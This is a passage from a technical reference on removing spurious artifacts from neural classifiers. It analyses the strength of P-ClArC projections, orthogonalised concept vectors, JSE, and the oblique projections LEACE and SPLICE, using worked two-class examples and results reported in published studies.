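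A reference point at the mean of one class makes the curve much steeper. At half strength the loss is 5.8 points instead of 0.7. All of the loss is in the positive class, while accuracy on the negative class rises from 97.7% to 99.7%. Moving the reference point z to the midpoint recovers 17.5 points at g = 0.75 without weakening the suppression, because the artifact's remaining effect doesn't depend on z. It therefore makes sense to correct the reference point before lowering the strength.

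The flat start requires a head that is optimal for artifact-free images, and a head trained with the artifact often isn't. If it has learned to rely on the artifact, its weights may tilt towards v. Take v = (0.8, 0.6) and w = (0.96, 0.28). At half strength, the projection undoes the tilt, and clean accuracy rises from 97.3% to 97.7%. At full strength, it falls to 88.5%. With the opposite tilt, w = (0.96, −0.28), half strength lowers clean accuracy by 1.9 points.

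The formula also assumes equal noise in all directions. In the earlier counterexample with correlated noise, where the cosine between v and the class difference is zero, even a half-strength projection lowers accuracy from 99.96% to 99.7%.

### When half strength is not enough

In the example, v points partly towards the positive class, so the artifact lowers accuracy on negative images. The next table, also calculated for this reference with z midway, shows how many negative images with the artifact the head classifies correctly. A weak artifact moves the activation 1 unit along v and initially adds 0.8 to the score. A strong one moves it 5 units and initially adds 4.

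| Strength g | Clean images | Negative images with the weak artifact | Negative images with the strong artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 88.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 97.6% | 89.8% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 97.0% | 90.8% | 18.7% |
| 0.75 | 95.0% | 90.8% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

For the weak artifact, full projection lowers clean accuracy by 9.2 points and doesn't improve accuracy on images with the artifact, since these lose class evidence too. Half-strength projection raises accuracy on those images by 2.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points. For the strong artifact, half-strength projection still leaves more than four in five of the affected images misclassified.

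A simple rule gives the smallest sufficient strength. Let P be the artifact's push on the score before correction and m the margin of a typical image, meaning its distance from the decision threshold. The remaining push is smaller than m if

g > 1 − m / P

When P is smaller than m, a typical image doesn't need the correction. For the strong artifact, P = 4 and m = 2, so the rule gives g = 0.5. The table shows that this is too low, because the projection shrinks the margin as well. At half strength the push is 2, but the average margin has fallen to 1.36. In this example the margin shrinks by the factor 1 − gc², and including this gives

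g > (P − m) / (P − c²m) = 2 / 2.72 ≈ 0.74

At that strength, the average affected image lies on the boundary, and about half of the affected images are still misclassified. Classifying 80% of them correctly takes a strength of about 0.92, where clean accuracy is 91.4%, only 2.9 points higher than with full projection.

In a real network, one can estimate P by adding the artifact to validation images and measuring how much the gap between the class scores changes. A cautious choice for m is the margin that 90% of the clean images exceed after the projection.

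Overall accuracy is a poor guide for choosing the projection strength if the artifact is rare. Suppose 5% of validation images are negative images with the strong artifact and the rest are clean. Of the five strengths in the table, g = 0.5 gives the highest overall accuracy, 93.1%, but the head misclassifies 81% of the images with the artifact.

### Studies that measure suppression and performance together

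The original P-ClArC formula of Anders and colleagues has no strength factor, and Delzer and Bender define the method in the same way. The closest theoretical counterpart is a method for vision-language models, which represent images and text as vectors in a shared space. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, remove only part of the component that carries an attribute such as gender. They scale each vector to length 1. If p is the original length of the attribute component and α the length that remains, the loss of utility is

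V(α) = 1 − αp − √(1 − α²) · √(1 − p²)

This is 1 minus the cosine between the old and new vectors. Full projection corresponds to α = 0 and has the largest loss.

Like the Gaussian curve, this one starts with a slope of zero. For p = 0.6, full projection has a utility loss of 0.20, while halving the attribute component has a loss of 0.057, or 28% as much. Lian and colleagues choose α to minimise the worst case over all possible weightings of fairness and utility, which makes the remaining component equal to the utility loss. By this reference's calculation, for p = 0.6 that removes 78% of the component with a utility loss of 0.13. But the cosine measures only how much the vector changed, not whether the lost part carried class evidence.

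*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the same tradeoff in terms of information. Perfect erasure removes all information about the concept, while "relaxed" erasure leaves some to preserve more utility.

Experiments also suggest that the last part of the suppression reduces accuracy the most. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) erases gender or race from text representations and controls the strength by varying how many dimensions are left. Beyond a certain point, removing more dimensions erased little more of the concept but significantly reduced performance on the main task. Lowering g works differently because it weakens the removal of one direction instead of sparing whole directions.

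Too strong a correction can reduce the fairness it is meant to improve. *Toward Robust Medical Fairness* (2025) varies a coefficient in a projection of text embeddings, where a larger value preserves more of the original meaning. Fairness was best at 60. Larger values left sensitive information in the embeddings, while much smaller ones harmed both fairness and accuracy.

Dreyer and colleagues found a similar turning point with RR-ClArC, which fine-tunes the head with a penalty on its sensitivity to the CAV. As they increased the penalty weight, accuracy on images with the artifact rose, then fell. They attribute such falls to imperfect CAVs or to artifacts entangled with useful directions. The weak artifact in the table above shows the same pattern even though its CAV has no error. They plot accuracy against the penalty weight only for images with the artifact, but a separate scatter plot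 also shows clean accuracy for every run.

A penalty weight is also harder to transfer between networks than g is. For the brightness artifact in hand X-rays, the best weight was 10⁸ for VGG16 and 5 · 10¹¹ for EfficientNet-B0, which is 5,000 times as large.

Other image studies limit the accuracy loss and choose the strength accordingly. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) switches off features that respond more strongly when a spurious cue is present. In one setting, it prioritises the worst-performing group as long as accuracy in the other groups drops by no more than 4%. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares tolerated losses, called slack, of 5% and 1%. The smaller slack had little effect on average accuracy on images with the artifact, but lowered it in tasks involving the class "carton". The paper suggests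 this happened because features similar to the artifact in some clean images protected the shared dimensions from pruning.

A method can also save accuracy without weakening the projection. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) projects out demographic directions and then adds back a neutral component along them, much as P-ClArC does with its reference point. Without the second step, fairness was similar but accuracy was slightly lower.

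In language models, researchers more often add a multiple of a concept vector than remove one. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses how this multiple, the steering strength, affects both the concept's probability and the model's prediction error. In the paper's simplified model, the probability of most words first rises with the strength and then falls, and words unrelated to the concept peak earlier. This suggests a "sweet spot" whose position depends on the input. The parallel with P-ClArC is loose, because added steering has no natural end point, whereas a projection stops at the reference value.

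Strength also has different units in different methods. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) addresses this by comparing several methods at matched angles between 0° and 180°. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) instead varies the statistical overlap between the concept and the useful information. As the overlap grew, erasure stayed essentially complete and utility fell gradually.

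### A study that measures only suppression

*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives reason to doubt that partial corrections always have partial effects. It interpolates between the weights of an image generator before and after unlearning a concept. A classifier recognised the concept in nearly 100% of the generated images over most of the range, then in 0% once the interpolation passed a threshold. The analysis doesn't cover the quality of other images at intermediate points. If an artifact behaved like this in a classifier, a projection weaker than the threshold would do almost nothing to remove the artifact's effect, even if it reduced clean accuracy very little.

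### How much there is to save

Dreyer and colleagues tested P-ClArC at full strength on twelve combinations of network and dataset. In seven, it improved accuracy on images with the artifact and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.1 points, so a weaker projection would save very little. The table shows the four combinations with large clean losses, where a weaker projection could help. All figures are percentages.

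| Network | Artifact | Clean accuracy, before and after | Accuracy with artifact, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness in hand X-rays | 78.2, 65.2 | 44.3, 35.1 |
| ResNet18 | Hidden pixel pattern in skin images | 81.8, 60.8 | 56.8, 59.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Hidden pixel pattern in skin images | 84.2, 19.7 | 62.9, 29.6 |
| VGG16 | Shirt collar in celebrity portraits | 93.7, 56.6 | 82.8, 60.8 |

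In three of these four cases, full correction lowered the network's accuracy on both kinds of image. In the fourth, the ResNet18 gained 3.1 points on images with the artifact but lost 21.0 on clean ones. If its curve resembled the Gaussian one, a strength of 0.5 or 0.75 would avoid most of that loss, but Dreyer and colleagues didn't test intermediate strengths.

When full projection improves accuracy on both clean images and images with the artifact, a weaker projection has no loss to prevent and can reduce the gain. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses a method inspired by P-ClArC to remove background features from a classifier trained on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the type of bird correlates with the background. Full removal raised overall accuracy by 4.3 points and accuracy in the worst-performing group by 17.9 points. The paper compares full removal only with random removal,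 not with weaker versions.

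## Can the artifact be removed while the class direction is kept?

Removing the artifact while keeping the class direction is only partly possible. Researchers have tried replacing the CAV with a vector orthogonal to the class direction. This prevents the damage caused by a badly estimated CAV, but if the artifact itself moves activations towards a class, that part of the artifact remains. They have also tried keeping the CAV but moving activations along a slanted path that leaves the class means in place. This removes the whole artifact and can prevent the boundary from shifting, but it can't restore class evidence that lay along the artifact's direction.

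### Penalising overlap between vectors

Researchers usually compute each CAV separately, so concepts that often occur together get similar vectors. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* instead fits the CAVs of all labelled concepts together, with the loss

L = L_CAV + α · ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV is the usual loss for fitting pattern vectors. The rows of C are the CAVs, so CCᵀ contains the cosine of every pair. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between CCᵀ and the identity matrix I, which CCᵀ would equal if all the CAVs were orthogonal. A pair with a cosine of 0.6 adds 2 · 0.6² = 0.72, because each pair appears twice in CCᵀ. With α = 0, training gives the ordinary CAVs, and with a very large α the vectors are orthogonal but probably close to random.

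The researchers tested this on VGG16 and ResNet18 networks, using the CelebA portraits and a set of FunnyBirds images in which most beak types appeared with one particular tail 70% of the time. After 300 rounds of fitting, the CAVs were orthogonal or nearly so for all four combinations of network and dataset.

The researchers checked whether each CAV still represented its concept by measuring how well it separates images with the concept from images without it, using AUROC (the AUC measure from the skin-cancer tests). Average AUROC fell only slightly, although it rose for some concepts and fell for others. In a separate test, they varied α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Values from 10⁻⁴ to 1 gave orthogonal CAVs and a slightly higher average AUROC than no penalty, but much larger values lowered AUROC drastically.

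The earlier experiment with a timestamp as a shortcut for blond hair tested whether the new vectors reduce collateral damage. A white box also appeared in 50% of the portraits with a timestamp and 10% of the others. The orthogonalised CAV, unlike the ordinary one, gave good accuracy on both clean images and images with the timestamp. The study presents these accuracies only in a bar chart.

The make-up of the training data may explain why the new vector worked. Suppose 15% of the portraits show blond hair and the researchers computed the timestamp's CAV from all portraits. Then 93% of the portraits with a timestamp show blond hair, compared with 10% of the rest. The pattern vector therefore contains the timestamp's own effect plus about 0.84 of the difference between blond and other portraits. The CAV for blond hair also contains some of the timestamp's effect.

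In a two-dimensional version of this case, calculated for this reference, the true directions for blond hair and the timestamp are orthogonal and their effects are equally large. The estimated timestamp CAV is 40° away from its true direction. Rotating the two CAVs apart by equal amounts until they are orthogonal reduces this error to 9°.

Computing the timestamp's CAV within one class, or from pairs of images with and without the timestamp, would remove the contamination by hair colour without any penalty. The study doesn't include that comparison.

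### When the artifact itself overlaps with the class

Orthogonalising works in this example because the true directions don't overlap. If they do, the new vector no longer matches the artifact's true direction. In the two-class model used throughout, the classes differ along (1, 0), and an artifact whose true direction has a cosine of 0.8 with that difference lies along v = (0.8, 0.6). Making v orthogonal to the class difference gives (0, 1).

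Projecting out (0, 1) leaves clean accuracy at 97.7%, but only because the head has weights (1, 0) and doesn't use the second number. An artifact that moves activations 5 units along v still adds 4 to the score, so the head still classifies only 2.3% of the affected negative images correctly. The projection would help a little if the head's weights were tilted towards the artifact direction. With weights (0.96, 0.28), it would remove 18% of what the artifact adds to the score.

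AUROC doesn't reveal this failure because it measures how well a direction separates images with this artifact from images without it, while the success of a projection depends on how closely the direction aligns with the artifact's effect. Within one class, the position along (0, 1) separates the two groups with an AUROC of 98.3%, compared with 99.98% for v itself. Yet projecting out (0, 1) leaves 80% of the length of the artifact's effect.

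The study offers two better kinds of evidence that its vectors still point towards their concepts. First, the researchers added the CAV for "necktie" to portraits inside an image generator. The ordinary CAV also added moustaches and glasses, while the orthogonalised one added little besides the necktie, but this evidence is a few example pictures. The second kind, accuracy on portraits with a timestamp, is more convincing because a vector that left most of the timestamp in place would have done badly there. However, it covers one artificial artifact that has no natural connection with hair colour.

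The bird networks of Bareeva and colleagues may be a harder case. The researchers computed the CAVs from matched images with and without each object, so a difference in class frequencies can't explain cosines as high as 0.90. If adding the object moves activations along a CAV with that cosine, projecting out a vector orthogonal to the class mean would leave 90% of the length of the object's effect.

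Before orthogonalising, one can also use matched images to average the change in activation when the artifact is added, then compute the cosine between that average and the class difference. If the cosine is near zero, any overlap in the CAV is an estimation error and is safe to remove, but if it is large, orthogonalising would keep part of the artifact.

### Fitting the artifact and the class together

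Filter vectors can also pick up class evidence, as in the earlier example of the classifier that used a cow's horns to detect grass. Holstege and colleagues developed joint subspace estimation (JSE) to prevent this. It works as follows:

1. Train one logistic regression to detect the artifact and another to predict the class, at the same time, with their weight vectors constrained to be orthogonal.
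2. Delete the class vector from a working copy of the activations and train both again. Repeat until no useful class vector remains, so that the artifact vector can no longer borrow class evidence.
3. Delete the resulting artifact vector from the activations and start again, in case the artifact occupies several directions.

JSE accepts an artifact vector only if statistical tests show that it detects the artifact better than always guessing the more common answer, and that it predicts the artifact better than it predicts the class. After the accepted vectors are projected out, a new linear head learns the task from the remaining activations.

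Holstege and colleagues tested JSE on Waterbirds with a ResNet50. In the version with the strongest correlation, 90% of the training images showed a bird on its usual background. The test images had no correlation between bird type and background. The table gives the accuracy for each type of bird, in percent.

| Correction | Birds on their usual background | Birds on the other background | Average |
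|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 and 92.0 | 77.5 and 72.9 | 86.7 |
| LEACE | 61.1 and 78.6 | 91.1 and 95.4 | 78.5 |
| JSE | 91.9 and 88.8 | 89.6 and 89.6 | 90.4 |

The uncorrected network is most accurate on birds shown against their usual backgrounds. After LEACE, a projection explained below, it is most accurate on the unusual ones, as if water had become evidence for a land bird. The same reversal occurred in an earlier two-dimensional example, where projecting out a contaminated CAV gave the artifact a negative weight. When both backgrounds were equally common in training, the three average accuracies were within 0.1 points of one another. The damage therefore came from the correlation between background and class in the training data, not from deleting a direction alone.

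On CelebA, where the task was to predict hair colour and the artifact was the person's sex, JSE raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 55.3% to 74.4% at the same strength of correlation. LEACE reached 59.6%.

Another experiment isolates the contamination by training BERT, a language model, to detect contradictions between sentences using only examples without exclamation marks at the end. The model should therefore not rely on these marks, and projecting out their direction should not lower accuracy. But every method except JSE did lower accuracy, and the losses grew with the correlation between the marks and contradiction in the data used to find that direction.

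JSE assumes that the artifact and class directions are orthogonal. Holstege and colleagues argue that this need not hold exactly, because in a high-dimensional space one can find orthogonal parts of the two concepts that still predict both well. This is a good reason to expect useful vectors, but it doesn't guarantee that the head will stop responding to the rest of the artifact.

On an ordinary BERT model, JSE was only about as good as the best other methods, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 81.4% to 63.4% as the correlation rose from 50% to 90%. The researchers suspect this happened because training had made the two concepts overlap in BERT's activations.

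### Removing the same direction along another path

The other approach keeps the artifact's direction and changes how far each activation moves along it. In the P-ClArC formula, v has two roles. It measures how much of the artifact an activation contains, and it sets the direction in which to subtract it. A second vector u can take over the measuring:

a' = a − v uᵀ(a − z), where uᵀv = 1

When uᵀv = 1, adding k units of the artifact raises the measured amount by exactly k, and the formula then subtracts all k, so every such u removes the artifact completely. P-ClArC uses u = v, which makes the projection orthogonal. Any other choice makes it oblique.

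LEACE uses the u that changes the activations as little as possible on average. Its v is a pattern vector, and u = Σ⁻¹v / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations. *LEACE* illustrates the advantage with four equally frequent points. Each point's second coordinate is the first plus 1 if the concept is present, or the first minus 1 if it is absent.

| Activation | Concept | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
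|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | present | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | absent | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | present | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | absent | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The points with the concept have a mean of (0, 1) and those without it (0, −1), so v = (0, 1). Orthogonal projection sets the second number to zero, which moves the points by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE uses u = (−1, 1) to compute the second number minus the first, which is exactly the concept's contribution. Subtracting only this contribution moves the points by an average squared distance of 1, and nobody can tell from the result whether the concept was present.

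Suppose the class is the sign of the first number and a frozen head reads only the second. Orthogonal projection sets the second number to zero for every point, so the head cannot distinguish the classes. With LEACE, the second number is 1 or −1, and the head classifies every point correctly. A refitted head would classify every point correctly after either projection, because both keep the first number.

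### SPLICE and its two constraints

LEACE makes a small change but takes no account of the classes. SPLICE, which Holstege and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a condition to protect them. If P is the projection matrix, Σₓz the covariance between the activations and the concept's label, and Σₓy their covariance with the class label, SPLICE requires

P Σₓz = 0  and  P Σₓy = Σₓy

The left equation prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept, and the right one keeps the covariance with the class unchanged. Among the projections that satisfy both, SPLICE has the smallest average squared change.

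With one artifact and two classes, each covariance is a single vector, the first along v and the second along the class difference d. The new requirement is then uᵀd = 0, so the measured amount of the artifact is the same at both class means.

A solution exists if no direction belongs to both the space spanned by Σₓz and the space spanned by Σₓy. For one artifact and two classes, this means v and d must not be parallel. The condition is harder to meet with many artifacts. If the span of the CAVs for the ten objects in the bird dataset contains any difference between class means, no projection can remove all ten artifacts and keep that difference.

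The earlier theorem on refitting, which assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, also applies to SPLICE. SPLICE can therefore outperform LEACE or an orthogonal projection only when the head is frozen or refitting penalises large weights. The researchers confirmed this by weakening the penalty, which made the differences between the methods disappear.

### Experiments with frozen and refitted heads

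In the most informative experiment, a BERT model predicted which of 28 professions a person had from a short biography. The researchers removed gender information from the model's last layer, comparing LEACE and SPLICE with SAL, which for a yes/no concept is an orthogonal projection along the pattern vector. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Projection | Frozen head | Refitted head |
|---|---|---|
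| None | 81.31 | 81.55 |
| SAL (orthogonal) | 78.35 | 81.47 |
| LEACE | 81.07 | 81.62 |
| SPLICE | 81.11 | 81.64 |

With a frozen head, the orthogonal projection lowered accuracy by 3.0 points. Refitting the head recovered nearly all of this, so the projection had removed little that a linear head could use. The refitted figures have standard errors of about 1.1 points, so a small permanent loss is still possible. LEACE avoided most of the loss without any information about professions, and SPLICE improved on it very little. Some of SAL's disadvantage may simply be due to its original form having no reference point.

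SPLICE had a clearer advantage when the concept and the class were strongly correlated. In another test, the model only had to recognise professors, and in the most extreme sample 90% of the men and 10% of the women were professors. SAL left 0.1% of the squared length of the class covariance, LEACE left 7% and SPLICE left all of it. By the sine law, SAL's 0.1% corresponds to a cosine above 0.999 between the gender and profession vectors.

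SPLICE had the best overall and worst-group accuracy in this setting after refitting with regularisation. A likely reason is that SAL had shrunk the class covariance to about 3% of its length. A head would need weights about 30 times as large to make up for that, which regularisation penalises.

Keeping the covariance doesn't guarantee that a frozen model behaves as before. The researchers removed gender stereotypes about professions from Llama language models while trying to preserve factual gender, as in "waitress". They measured the factor by which each one-unit increase in a factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". In Llama 2 7B, this factor was 15.7 before projection, 5.9 after SAL, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.0 to 13.4 with SPLICE, which was still higher than with the other projections.

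A refitted head can learn to rely on the unwanted concept again through whatever traces remain. In a biography experiment by Belrose and colleagues, refitting after LEACE raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%. But it also widened the gap between men and women in how often the model recognised their profession correctly, from 0.084 to 0.158, compared with 0.198 before LEACE.

Oblique projections are also riskier in the middle of a network because, unlike orthogonal projections, they can make activations larger. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of some language models, the activations grew until the output was no longer a valid number. They solved this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection that deletes the same directions. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

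The only images in the SPLICE study are CelebA portraits. The researchers applied the projections directly to the pixels to remove smiles while preserving glasses. SPLICE tended to darken the glasses of people who wore them and lighten the area around the eyes of those who didn't. The experiment shows what SPLICE preserves but doesn't measure a classifier's accuracy. Nobody appears to have tested SPLICE against P-ClArC on an artifact in an image classifier.

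### The oblique projection in the two-class example

The two-class model shows what an image classifier could gain. The numbers here were calculated for this reference, again with class means (2, 0) and (−2, 0), independent noise of standard deviation 1, a frozen head with weights (1, 0), and v = (0.8, 0.6). To keep the class means in place, u must be orthogonal to (1, 0) and satisfy uᵀv = 1, which gives u = (0, 1.67).

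- The measured amount of the artifact is 1.67 times the second number, which averages zero in both classes.
- Subtracting this amount along v lowers the first number by 0.8 · 1.67 = 1.33 times the second.
- The mean scores stay at 2 and −2, but noise from the second number now enters the score. Its standard deviation rises from 1 to √(1 + 1.33²) = 1.67.
- The means lie 2 / 1.67 = 1.2 standard deviations from the boundary, so the accuracy is 88.5%.

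An oblique projection that keeps the distance between the class means gives the same accuracy as P-ClArC. An orthogonal projection multiplies this distance by sin θ, while the oblique projection multiplies the noise in the score by 1 / sin θ, so the ratio of separation to noise is the same.

The oblique projection prevents the shift caused by a one-sided reference point. Moving z from the midpoint to the negative mean doesn't change uᵀz, so the boundary doesn't move. The table compares the methods, where LEACE uses the covariance of the clean images. The last column repeats the test with the strong artifact and z at the midpoint.

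| Correction | Clean accuracy, z midway | Clean accuracy, z at the negative mean | Negative images with the strong artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| P-ClArC with an orthogonalised CAV | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| P-ClArC with the true direction | 88.5% | 58.7% | 88.5% |
| LEACE | 88.5% | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Oblique, class means kept | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

A frozen head can lose accuracy even when the projection preserves the class means. In the earlier counterexample with correlated noise, v is already orthogonal to the class difference, so the oblique projection is identical to P-ClArC and lowers accuracy by the same amount.

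The extra noise also grows quickly as the directions approach each other, from 2.3 times the original at a cosine of 0.9 to 7.1 times at 0.99. A linear head can tolerate this as well as it tolerates the shrunken means, but a head with several layers may receive activations far outside the range it was trained on.

### The part that no projection recovers

A better estimate of the artifact's direction avoids the accuracy loss caused by a contaminated CAV. An oblique projection can correct a shifted boundary, as can a balanced reference point or a refitted head. But if the artifact's true direction carries class evidence, any projection that completely removes that direction also removes the evidence.

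This limit applies because a projection treats all images alike. Belrose and colleagues also derive a version of LEACE for cases where the concept's label is known for every image. This version subtracts the average effect of the label and leaves the other variation along v intact. In the example, subtracting 5 units along v only from the images with the strong artifact would restore their accuracy to 97.7% without changing the clean images. This requires a reliable artifact detector and an artifact that has nearly the same effect in every image. Band-aids may not meet the second requirement because they vary in size, colour and position.
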